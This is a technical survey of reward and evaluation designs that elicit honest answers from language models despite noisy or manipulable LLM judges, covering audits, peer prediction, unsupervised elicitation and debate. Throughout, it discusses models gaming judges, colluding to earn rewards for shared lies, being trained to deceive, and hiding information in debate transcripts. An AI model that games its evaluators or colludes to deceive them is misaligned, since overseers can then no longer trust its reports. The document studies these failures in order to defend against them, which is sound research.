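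Rare checks require large penalties. One version of their simplest mechanism retests with probability θr and has a lowest grade of 1/4 − 1/θ². If reports are spread evenly and the examiner retests 5 per cent of students on average, θ is 0.1 and the lowest grade is −99.75. The audited score can meet the same requirements with a smaller penalty. The examiner gives everyone 1/4 + r², then adds (2r/π)(s − r) for students selected at a constant rate π. The expected grade is the same, but the lowest grade at a 5 per cent rate is −38.75. Meir and colleagues conjecture that if grades cannot be negative, no mechanism for noisy checks beats a mixture of checking everyone and giving everyone the top grade. This would seriously restrict how students could be graded, but a training reward can be negative.

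### Keeping the report out of the label

Audits cancel the judge's errors on average. Evaluators can also limit how an answer can influence the process that labels it. Della Penna gives the example of companies that submit plans for moving a client's computer system. The client reads every plan before choosing one, so the plans should influence the choice. But the payment should depend on evidence that the paid company did not write, such as hidden tests or a later audit. Two separate calls to a language model do not achieve this if the second call's input includes the paid company's plan or its own summary of it.

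This separation is harder when a judge grades an answer, because the label is about the answer itself. The evaluator can hide the stated confidence and can also use what Della Penna calls hardening, which reduces a text to an official record of its claims. For example, two persuasive paragraphs about Mercury become the single word "Mercury". Hardening can discard useful detail, and instructions hidden in the text can manipulate the model that extracts the claims.

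A stricter option is to have the judge answer the question before it sees the model's answer, then have a program compare the two. The wording of the model's answer then has no influence on the label, so leakage is zero. But if the judge wrongly answers "Venus", the program fails the correct answer, "Mercury", every time. The model then does best under the calibration reward by answering "Venus" with full confidence.

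Some designs do not completely remove the report's influence, and the evaluator can measure what remains with Della Penna's ghost reference, which runs the same judge on a randomly drawn report. Let ε* be the largest difference in the judge's label probabilities between any two reports, and let a reference's leakage be the largest difference between its label probabilities and those for any report. The ghost's label probabilities are an average over possible reports, so its leakage is at most ε*. Any reference that ignores the report has a leakage of at least ε*/2, because by the triangle inequality it must differ by at least that much from the label probabilities for one of the two most different reports. The ghost's leakage is therefore at most twice the smallest possible.

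For the judge that defers to stated confidence with λ = 0.2, the probability that "Mercury" passes ranges from 0.56 to 0.76, so ε* = 0.2. A ghost that draws the stated confidence uniformly from 0 to 1 has a pass probability of 0.66 and a leakage of 0.1, the smallest possible. A ghost that always states a confidence of zero has a pass probability of 0.56 and a leakage of 0.2, twice the minimum. Neither leakage figure measures whether the judge's verdicts are correct. If the judge passed "Mercury" 5 per cent of the time whatever the model said, either ghost would have the same pass probability as the model, and the measured leakage would be zero.

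Della Penna also shows that when a group's collective decision determines each member's payment, the incentive to be honest can nearly vanish as the group grows. In the example, each adviser receives a signal about each of two yes-or-no facts, and each signal is right with probability p. The decision depends on the majority report for each fact, and each payment depends only on the decision and the truth, so a lie can change the payment only when the other advisers are evenly split. If p = 0.7 and payments range from 0 to 1, honesty adds at most 0.10 to an adviser's expected payment with 11 advisers per fact, and at most 0.00001 with 101. Paying each adviser for agreeing with the majority of the others raises the gain from honesty to 0.32 with 11 advisers and 0.40 with 101, but it also rewards agreement when the majority is wrong.

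### Random settlement and larger payments

Della Penna also analyses audits without the 1/π weight, in which the evaluator scores the report against a reference label with probability π and against the judge's label otherwise. This reduces leakage from ε to (1 − π)ε. If the judge ignores the report, the best report under the Brier score is πp + (1 − π)q, so auditing 5 per cent of answers removes only 5 per cent of the distortion. The audited score, which uses the weight, removes all of it with the same number of audits but has a higher variance. In the persuasion example, a plain reward for passing would favour the more accurate answer only if the evaluator used the true labels for more than 35 per cent of answers.

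The 2Lε bound gives a sufficient audit rate. If γ is the margin for honesty and D is the model's outside interest, honesty is safe when

π > 1 − (γ − D)/(2Lε)

The evaluator must audit more than 80 per cent of answers to rule out Brier misreports of 20 percentage points or more when ε = 0.1 and D = 0. If the judge costs one cent per label and the reference costs a dollar, this raises the average cost to about 80 cents. To guarantee exact honesty among all possible reports, the evaluator would have to audit every answer.

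Without the weight, the lottery must be independent of the report, or an adviser could misreport wherever checks are rare. Della Penna suggests using a public source of random numbers or a seed committed in advance. The alternative of collecting both labels and punishing disagreement has the same flaw as other penalties, because two noisy labels can differ even when the adviser is honest.

Larger payments cannot replace these checks because, as the earlier pandering example showed, they can outweigh an outside interest D but not leakage. If m is the margin that the score alone provides, the evaluator must multiply payments by more than

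D/(m − 2Lε)

With L = 1, m = 0.04 and D = 0.1, the multiplier is 5 at ε = 0.01, 10 at ε = 0.015 and 50 at ε = 0.019. At ε = 0.02 the denominator is zero, and no payment is large enough. Audits can reduce ε until payments work again. At ε = 0.03, for example, settling half the answers by the reference label lowers ε to 0.015, and a multiplier above 10 is enough. This assumes that D stays fixed, but a company whose contract grows with the client's budget has more to gain from a lie as payments rise.

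Reducing leakage can gradually shrink the misreport, even before leakage is low enough to guarantee honesty. Under the Brier score with the deferring judge, halving λ from 0.2 to 0.1 moves the best report for a belief of 0.7 from 0.767 to 0.725. Della Penna concludes that reductions short of the level that guarantees honesty have no value for incentives, but this is true only of the worst-case guarantee.

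### Privacy as a limit on influence

Testing can show that leakage is at least a certain size, but no test can cover every answer a model might write. Della Penna therefore proposes an upper limit based on differential privacy, a method for preventing one person's data from noticeably changing a published result. Here the report takes the place of the personal data. If replacing the report can multiply the probability of any label by at most e^δ, leakage is at most

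1 − e^(−δ)

These limits also add up across the parts of a process. If one part satisfies the limit with δ = 0.01, and the next satisfies it with δ = 0.02 whatever the first produced, the whole process satisfies it with δ = 0.03. Testing each part separately would not guarantee this. Suppose one checker returns a random bit, and a second returns the same bit for an honest report and the opposite bit for a lie. Each bit alone looks random in both cases, but comparing the two shows whether the report was a lie.

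The obvious way to achieve privacy is to flip the judge's final label at random with probability f. The largest possible ratio between label probabilities is then (1 − f)/f. Certifying a leakage of at most 0.02 this way takes f of about 0.495, which leaves even a perfect judge right only 50.5 per cent of the time. Della Penna leaves the trade-off between privacy and information to future work, but the Brier score gives a simple answer for this case. If the evaluator converts the report into a forecast of the flipped label, f + (1 − 2f)r, the expected score is

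(1 − 2f)² × (expected score without flips) − f(1 − f)

Flipping does not change the best report. It reduces the report's influence and the judge's information by the same factor, so the incentive to manipulate is smaller but remains.

Noise helps more if it hides the stated confidence before the judge reads it. Suppose the evaluator replaces it with a random number nine times in ten. For the deferring judge, this reduces the leakage from 0.2 to 0.02 without changing the judge's own assessment of the answer. The random numbers add a bias, but the evaluator knows their distribution and can correct for it.

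### Bias-bounded evaluation

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) adapt ideas from differential privacy to a judge's scores in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*. They first measure how much the scores move when they randomly change one answer, for example its formatting, but keep its relevant content the same. They then shrink all the scores towards a central value and add random noise. The method guarantees that a random change of this kind moves the full list of scores by more than a tolerance τ with probability at most δ.

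The guarantee covers the changes the evaluator measured and unknown changes whose typical effect is no larger. It applies to one fixed set of answers and needs no human labels. It does not cover accuracy, because the goal is the judgment the same judge would have made without the unwanted influence, and Feuer and colleagues state that this judgment need not be correct.

The tests used Arena-Hard Auto and four judges, including GPT-4o-mini and QwQ-32B. The adjusted results correlated 61 to 99 per cent with the original rankings, and most combinations of judge and bias exceeded 80 per cent. The strength of the guarantee is uncertain because the paper gives τ as 0.5 in the abstract and 0.05 in the description of the experiments.

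The formulas show that shrinkage, not noise, provides the guarantee. The noise has a maximum size but no minimum, and Feuer and colleagues note that less noise makes the scores more useful. Let Δ be the root-mean-square movement of the scores before shrinkage. The shrinkage factor must be below

τ / [Δ·√(2/δ)]

With Δ = 0.5, τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the scores must shrink to about 7 per cent of their original spread, and with τ = 0.05, to 0.7 per cent. This reduces both the effects of bias and the real differences between answers, and stretching the scores back to their original range restores both. Multiplying every reward by the same factor does not change which answer has the highest expected reward. Many training algorithms also divide rewards by their spread, which would undo the shrinkage.

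The guarantee also averages over random changes to a single answer, whereas a model in training can learn the most effective change and use it in every answer. A rewording that strongly sways the judge but comes up in only 1 per cent of random draws could satisfy the limit at δ = 0.01, and the model could still learn it. Bias-bounded evaluation therefore limits accidental variation in a published score but does not limit deliberate influence on it.

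### When no trusted label exists

Of these designs, only those that use a trusted label can correct a judge that is wrong about the answer itself. For some questions, such as a forecast of next year's election, that label is only available later, and for others it may never be available. If the engineer in the earlier example, who misses subtle bugs, also audited the code, the audit would only repeat the mistake.

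Auditing other questions more often does not help with the questions that nobody can check. The proof for the audited score requires a positive audit rate on every question, just as the weighted conditional forecasts require a positive probability for every condition. If a model can recognise the uncheckable questions, its best policy is to predict the judge's verdict on those and report honestly on the rest. If it cannot tell them apart, and they make up a share u of the questions, its best report under the Brier score is (1 − u)p + uq, where p is its average belief and q is the average chance of a pass. With u = 0.1, the report differs from p by a tenth of the gap between p and q.

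*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) compares random checks with peer prediction, which scores a report by its correlation with other people's reports. Peer prediction was designed for cases where the truth is expensive or unavailable. However, *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that, under conditions it calls very natural, random checks alone require less access to the truth than random checks combined with any of the general peer-prediction methods it examined.

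## Scoring models by other models' answers

When nobody can supply a trusted label, an evaluator can still collect several models' answers to the same question. Peer prediction uses these answers in place of labels and assumes that the models do not make the same mistakes for the same reasons.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

The surrogate score needs the error rates of whatever supplies the label. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, estimate them from the reports alone. Suppose several models each state the probability that a claim is true, for a large number of claims. The evaluator then takes these steps:

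1. Give each claim to at least three models.
2. Turn each report into a label by a random draw, so that a report of 0.7 becomes a 1 with probability 0.7 and a 0 otherwise.
3. To score a model, pick a random peer's label for the same claim and use it as Z.
4. Estimate the peers' average e0 and e1 from how often they agree.
5. Put these rates into the surrogate formula.

The fourth step uses three frequencies. Let a be the share of claims that are true. If peers err independently, the chances that one, two or three of them all pass a claim are

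a(1 − e1) + (1 − a)e0
a(1 − e1)² + (1 − a)e0²
a(1 − e1)³ + (1 − a)e0³

Suppose the evaluator observes 62, 50.2 and 44.06 per cent. Solving the equations shows that peers pass 60 per cent of the claims with probability 0.9 and the other 40 per cent with probability 0.2, but not which group is true. Either most claims are true and the peers are good judges (e0 = 0.2, e1 = 0.1), or most are false and the peers usually judge wrongly (e0 = 0.9, e1 = 0.8). This is the ambiguity from the two-worlds proof, and the evaluator can resolve it with one bit of prior information, namely whether more than half of the claims are true. Liu and colleagues prove that agreement among four or more peers adds no further information.

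With enough claims and models, honesty is the best strategy whatever the other models do, provided that their average report carries some information. The proof assumes that the claims are a priori alike, that each model follows the same reporting strategy on all of them, and that the models' information is independent given the truth. Liu and colleagues say that no mechanism without access to the truth can elicit honest predictions if the models share other information they could use to coordinate.

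Tests of the method used 14 datasets of human forecasts and quiz answers. Its Brier and log scores correlated above 0.8 with the true scores on nine datasets, compared with at most six for the next best method. People with different sources of information are probably closer to independent than language models trained on much the same text.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score written answers instead of probabilities. They use a small language model, which they call the expert although it may know much less than the models it scores. The expert calculates the probability of one model's answer, the target, before and after reading another model's answer, the source. The source earns

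ln Pr(target | source) − ln Pr(target)

Every model takes both roles, and its final score is its average as a source.

Suppose the expert initially assigns probability 0.2 to "Mercury" and 0.8 to "Venus". The probability it assigns to another model saying "Mercury" becomes 0.6 after it reads an answer of "Mercury", or 0.1 after it reads "Venus". The table gives the rewards.

| Source's answer | Target answers "Mercury" | Target answers "Venus" |
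|---|---|---|
| "Mercury" | ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 | ln(0.4/0.8) = −0.69 |
| "Venus" | ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.69 | ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.12 |

If a model shares the expert's probabilities and has concluded "Mercury", its expected score is 0.38 for answering "Mercury" and −0.37 for answering "Venus". If it has concluded "Venus", its expected score is 0.04 for answering "Venus" and −0.51 for answering "Mercury". Agreement on "Mercury", the surprising answer, scores about nine times as much as agreement on "Venus", the popular one, so "Mercury" is the better answer whenever more than 31 per cent of the targets give it, whereas a majority vote would require more than half.

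Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all models and experts have the same prior probabilities. Each model then does best by being honest when the others are, and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. This guarantee is weaker than that of Liu and colleagues, which holds whatever the others do.

A second theorem allows different priors if they come from a common population and there are enough participants and experts. The required number depends on upper limits on how much one answer can reveal about another and how far the priors differ, both measured in logarithms. If these limits add up to 2, and the evaluator wants 95 per cent confidence that lying gains no more than 0.1, a question with four options needs about 1,500 participants and as many experts. Free text of up to 1,023 characters needs about 1.6 million of each. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary,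 so smaller groups might also work, but the theorem provides little assurance about the training experiment, which used four participants and one expert.

### Small experts and large models

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller, to score answers from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which had instructions to deceive. Training on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers restored most of the lost accuracy. Training on an ordinary judge's rewards restored less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The researchers used the true labels of their 37,079 questions only to measure accuracy.

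The training pairs were fixed in advance, so the model could not keep searching for answers that exploit the expert. Three of the four participants were also honest. The experiment is therefore a mild test of endogenous noise.

In a separate comparison, Qiu and colleagues had copies of one model answer either honestly or deceptively, and measured how well each scoring method told them apart. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's scores were worse than random guessing. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the gap exceeded 100 times. The researchers suggest that a weak expert cannot work out the answer itself, so it relies more on the source, and a misleading source harms its predictions more.

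A score that detects an instruction to deceive may not detect wrong answers. The next table shows the correlation between each score and correctness for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the scoring model | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
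| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the two largest experts, wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome are naturally low, and that the correlation between average score and average accuracy by subject is 0.50. That correlation varies, however, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, which includes the "Mercury" question.

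A small expert isn't always the better choice. Honest answers outscored deceptive ones on 81 per cent of questions when Qwen2.5-7B scored a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but on only 44 per cent when Qwen2.5-3B scored one with 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing candidate experts on questions with known answers, which reintroduces a few trusted labels.

### A bounded measure of shared information

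The logarithmic reward has no upper limit. A source that raises the probability of a target from one in a million to nearly 1 earns 13.8, over 12 times the reward for agreeing on "Mercury". Two models that insert the same strange phrase into their answers could earn such a reward even if both answers are wrong.

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a score that cannot exceed 1. They show a language model two responses and ask whether both come from the same source, such as the same news article. Real pairs share a source, while shuffled pairs combine responses to different sources. The score is the share of real pairs that the model accepts plus the share of shuffled pairs that it rejects, minus 1. If the model accepts 90 per cent of real pairs and rejects 85 per cent of shuffled ones, the score is 0.75. This is the discrimination J, applied to recognising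 real pairs instead of correct answers. It gives a lower bound on a form of mutual information, which measures how far two models' responses are from being independent.

The defence against gaming comes from the data processing inequality. Rewriting information a model already has cannot increase the true mutual information between its response and another model's. The inequality does not apply to the estimated value, which a rewrite can still raise by misleading the model that compares the pairs.

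The bounded measure also has a statistical advantage. Without assumptions about the responses, an evaluator who sees N pairs cannot rule out that the real distribution has only 2kN² equally likely pairs, where 1/k is the accepted chance of an unlucky sample. For such a distribution, Shannon's mutual information, the usual logarithmic measure, is at most ln(2kN²). With N = 1,000 and k = 20, no method can reliably certify more than 17.5 nats, and certifying ten more would take about 148 times as much data. The limit for the bounded measure is 1 − 1/(2kN²), which is almost its maximum. These are upper limits on what any method can certify, so they do not show that a particular language model will get close to them.

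Robertson and Koyejo tested the score on translations, summaries and reviews of scientific papers, with about 30 ways of writing each response. A pair of faithful responses outscored a pair with one problematic response 70 to 77 per cent of the time on translations and summaries, but only 54 per cent on reviews. They then altered summaries of Reddit posts in four ways, for example by changing the case of every fifth letter or inserting tags, and the figure fell from 77 per cent to between 71 and 76. The same language model, judging with the original post, achieved 54 to 67 per cent. A judge without the post stayed near 50 per cent, but it had hardly separated good from bad summaries before the changes.

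All four changes raised the raw bounded score, by 0.03 to 0.11, so training on that score would reward a model for making them. Boundedness does not fully explain the results. A rival method based on log-probabilities lost less of its separation between good and bad summaries, although it started with less. Robertson and Koyejo did not test a model that deliberately packs its response with source details to increase the overlap.

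### Agreement beyond chance

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) applies peer prediction to websites whose owners want them included in an AI-written search summary. To score one site, a language model drafts a summary from the other sites, splits it into claims, and records whether the site being scored supports, contradicts or ignores each claim. The site's owner therefore cannot choose the claims used to score it.

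The score for two sites is how often they agree on the same claim minus how often they agree on different claims. If half of the claims are true and both sites are wrong 10 per cent of the time, they agree on 82 per cent of shared claims and 50 per cent of mismatched ones, for a score of 0.32. A site that supports everything agrees equally often in both cases and scores zero. If both sites take a position on every claim, the expected score is

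2a(1 − a) × J of the site × J of its peer

Honest reporting gives a site its highest J, and so its highest expected score as long as its peers' average J is positive.

The system includes sites that score above a threshold. As the number of claims grows, honesty becomes at least as good as any other strategy and better than an uninformed one. A stronger theorem shows that, with enough claims, honesty is strictly better than every strategy that changes at least a fraction φ of the site's honest positions. This theorem assumes symmetric noise, where errors are equally common on true and false claims, which is not the case for the LLM judges measured earlier. The assumption may be stronger than necessary, because changing a fraction φ of the positions lowers J by at least that fraction even if the noise is asymmetric.

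A more serious limitation is that the theorem's sufficient condition requires far more claims than a search summary contains. Suppose a site has J = 0.7 and takes a position on 80 per cent of claims, half of which are true, and its peers' average J is 0.5 after allowing for the claims they ignore. To ensure that the site gains less than 5 per cent of the value of inclusion by lying, the condition requires about 21,000 claims if φ = 0.2 and about 3,400 if φ = 0.5.

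The experiments were more encouraging. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the share of summaries with the correct answer rose from 25 per cent to 72 per cent. It reached only 39 per cent when the system kept only claims with majority support. Most of the sources were paraphrases of the reference answer and only two were wrong, so correct sources were in the majority by design. Jiang and colleagues also added four coordinated sources that contradicted every claim. These scored close to zero, whereas a majority-based score rewarded them.

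### Shared errors and collusion

A source that contradicts everything is easy to discount because its answers carry no information, but coordinated lies about particular claims are informative about one another. Suppose three honest sites and five colluding ones know the truth about every claim, half of the claims are true, and the colluders always state the opposite of the truth. By the formula above, each colluder scores about 0.07 and each honest site about −0.21. At the threshold of 0.06 that Jiang and colleagues used, the summary would draw only on the colluders.

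Shared training data can have the same effect without collusion. Suppose 60 per cent of claims are true, 30 per cent are ordinary falsehoods and 10 per cent are popular misconceptions, such as the belief about Venus. Each peer passes true claims and misconceptions 90 per cent of the time, and ordinary falsehoods 10 per cent of the time. The agreement equations then fit perfectly with 70 per cent true claims and e0 = e1 = 0.1, although the real e0 is 0.30. The evaluator's one bit of prior information is correct, and the evaluator cannot detect the mistake from further agreement data. Under the resulting surrogate score, a model that correctly classifies the claim about Venus as false gets its best expected score by reporting (0.9 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1, which means certainty that the claim is true.

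The logarithmic reward fails in a similar way. A model that knows the answer is "Mercury", but expects only 10 per cent of its peers to say so, earns an average of −0.51 for answering honestly and 0.04 for answering "Venus". If the model believes the answer is "Venus", saying so is honest and the elicitation has worked, but the user still gets the wrong answer.

Qiu and colleagues reply to the objection that their method only rewards similarity to an honest majority. They repeated the comparison with models from three different families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. The advantage of small experts persisted in both cases, and also with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to deceive.

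Qiu and colleagues report mixed results on collusion. In groups of four models, a Mistral-7B expert penalised a single deceptive model but rewarded deception when two or more were deceptive. The much smaller SmolLM-360M still favoured honesty when two were deceptive, and gave conflicting results when three were. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, a single model that switched from deception to honesty raised its own score on average, whatever the others did. Models that had learned to tell the same specific lies would be a harder test. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover collusion.

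Robertson and Koyejo accept that their score measures information shared with peers, not correctness, and advise against using it alone to rank models. In their data, for example, reviews that misreported a paper's results scored 0.89, almost the same as the 0.90 for faithful reviews. A judge with the source material separated them better, scoring them 0.57 and 0.70 respectively.

### Looking for agreement within one model

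Unsupervised elicitation applies a similar idea to a single model. One technique appends "yes" to one copy of a question about whether a claim is true and "no" to another, then compares the model's internal activations on the two copies. It searches for a direction in which the two copies have opposite values, as they should if the direction represents truth. The search needs no labels, but features other than truth can also meet this condition.

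*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog in March, reports stress tests of such techniques on two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On a dataset of political statements, most techniques detected political leaning even though the prompt asked for truth. On online comments, they detected toxicity when the prompt asked for something else.

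Unbalanced data caused further problems. The researchers trained on sets in which 50, 99 or 100 per cent of the examples were safe computer commands, then asked for a ranking of safe and malicious commands. The unsupervised techniques performed poorly on the balanced set and often did worse on the others. Liu and colleagues' method also depends on the balance of true and false claims, but their evaluator has one bit of information about that balance.

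In another test, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. The techniques often labeled the opinions with at least as much confidence as the mathematics. One came to label every liberal opinion as correct.

Combining techniques or adding labelled examples from an easier task sometimes helped, but no technique reliably passed all three kinds of test. Canavan and colleagues note that some of their datasets are artificial and that they did not test every approach. They also warn that failures may go unnoticed, because people most need these techniques where they have no labels to check the results.

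### Debate

Debate is meant to reduce the judge's error by giving it an easier question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a 2024 protocol in which one model defends the result of a long computation. At each step, the model states the probability that the next bit is 1. A second model, the cross-examiner, can stop the debate and dispute that probability. The judge then checks only the disputed step, using samples from an oracle that represents human judgment. If the cross-examiner never objects, the last bit of the computation is the verdict.

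An earlier theorem guarantees that a model defending a correct claim can win at least two thirds of the time, whatever its opponent does. Holland and colleagues prove that a model defending a false claim against an honest cross-examiner wins at most about 35 per cent of the time, if it estimates each step well and adds at most a small bias to its statements. For such models, the verdict is a label with J of at least about 0.32 on every claim, so the noise is bounded. The verdict's errors are also random in this setting, so taking the majority verdict of repeated debates reduces them. With 11 debates, the majority verdict would be wrong about a correct claim at most 12 per cent of the time.

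These results need strong assumptions. The computation must be K-Lipschitz, meaning small errors in its steps change the final probability by at most K times as much. The oracle's answers must be independent each time the judge asks. Even with K = 1, the proof requires the judge to draw tens of millions of samples for one disputed step. The cross-examiner must also be honest and able to find a bad step. If both models learned the same falsehood, neither will object to it, and if the human judgment behind the oracle is wrong about a step, the error counts as the truth in the debate.

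Holland and colleagues mainly study what a debate can convey besides its verdict. In their example, a model correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses evidence that suggests neglected maintenance. In the formal version, the model shifts every stated probability up or down by Δ, depending on a hidden fact. The shift hardly changes the model's chance of winning if Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is about 150 × K. If each step's true probability is between 0.01 and 0.99, the information the transcript reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until it reaches a constant share of the total. With K = 1, the limit on Δ is about 0.0004, so Δ² times the number of steps reaches 1 only after almost 6 million steps.

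The cross-examiner can partly remedy this by also challenging the average deviation over the last W steps. A model whose bias is at least 1/(d√W) then wins at most one in 150 debates, while an unbiased model with a correct claim still wins at least 60 per cent of the time. A window of 256 steps can catch a bias of 1/(16d). Smaller biases still go undetected, and a longer window gives the judge more work. The paper reports no experiments. In a debate in ordinary language, the judge could not sample the true probability of a disputed step.
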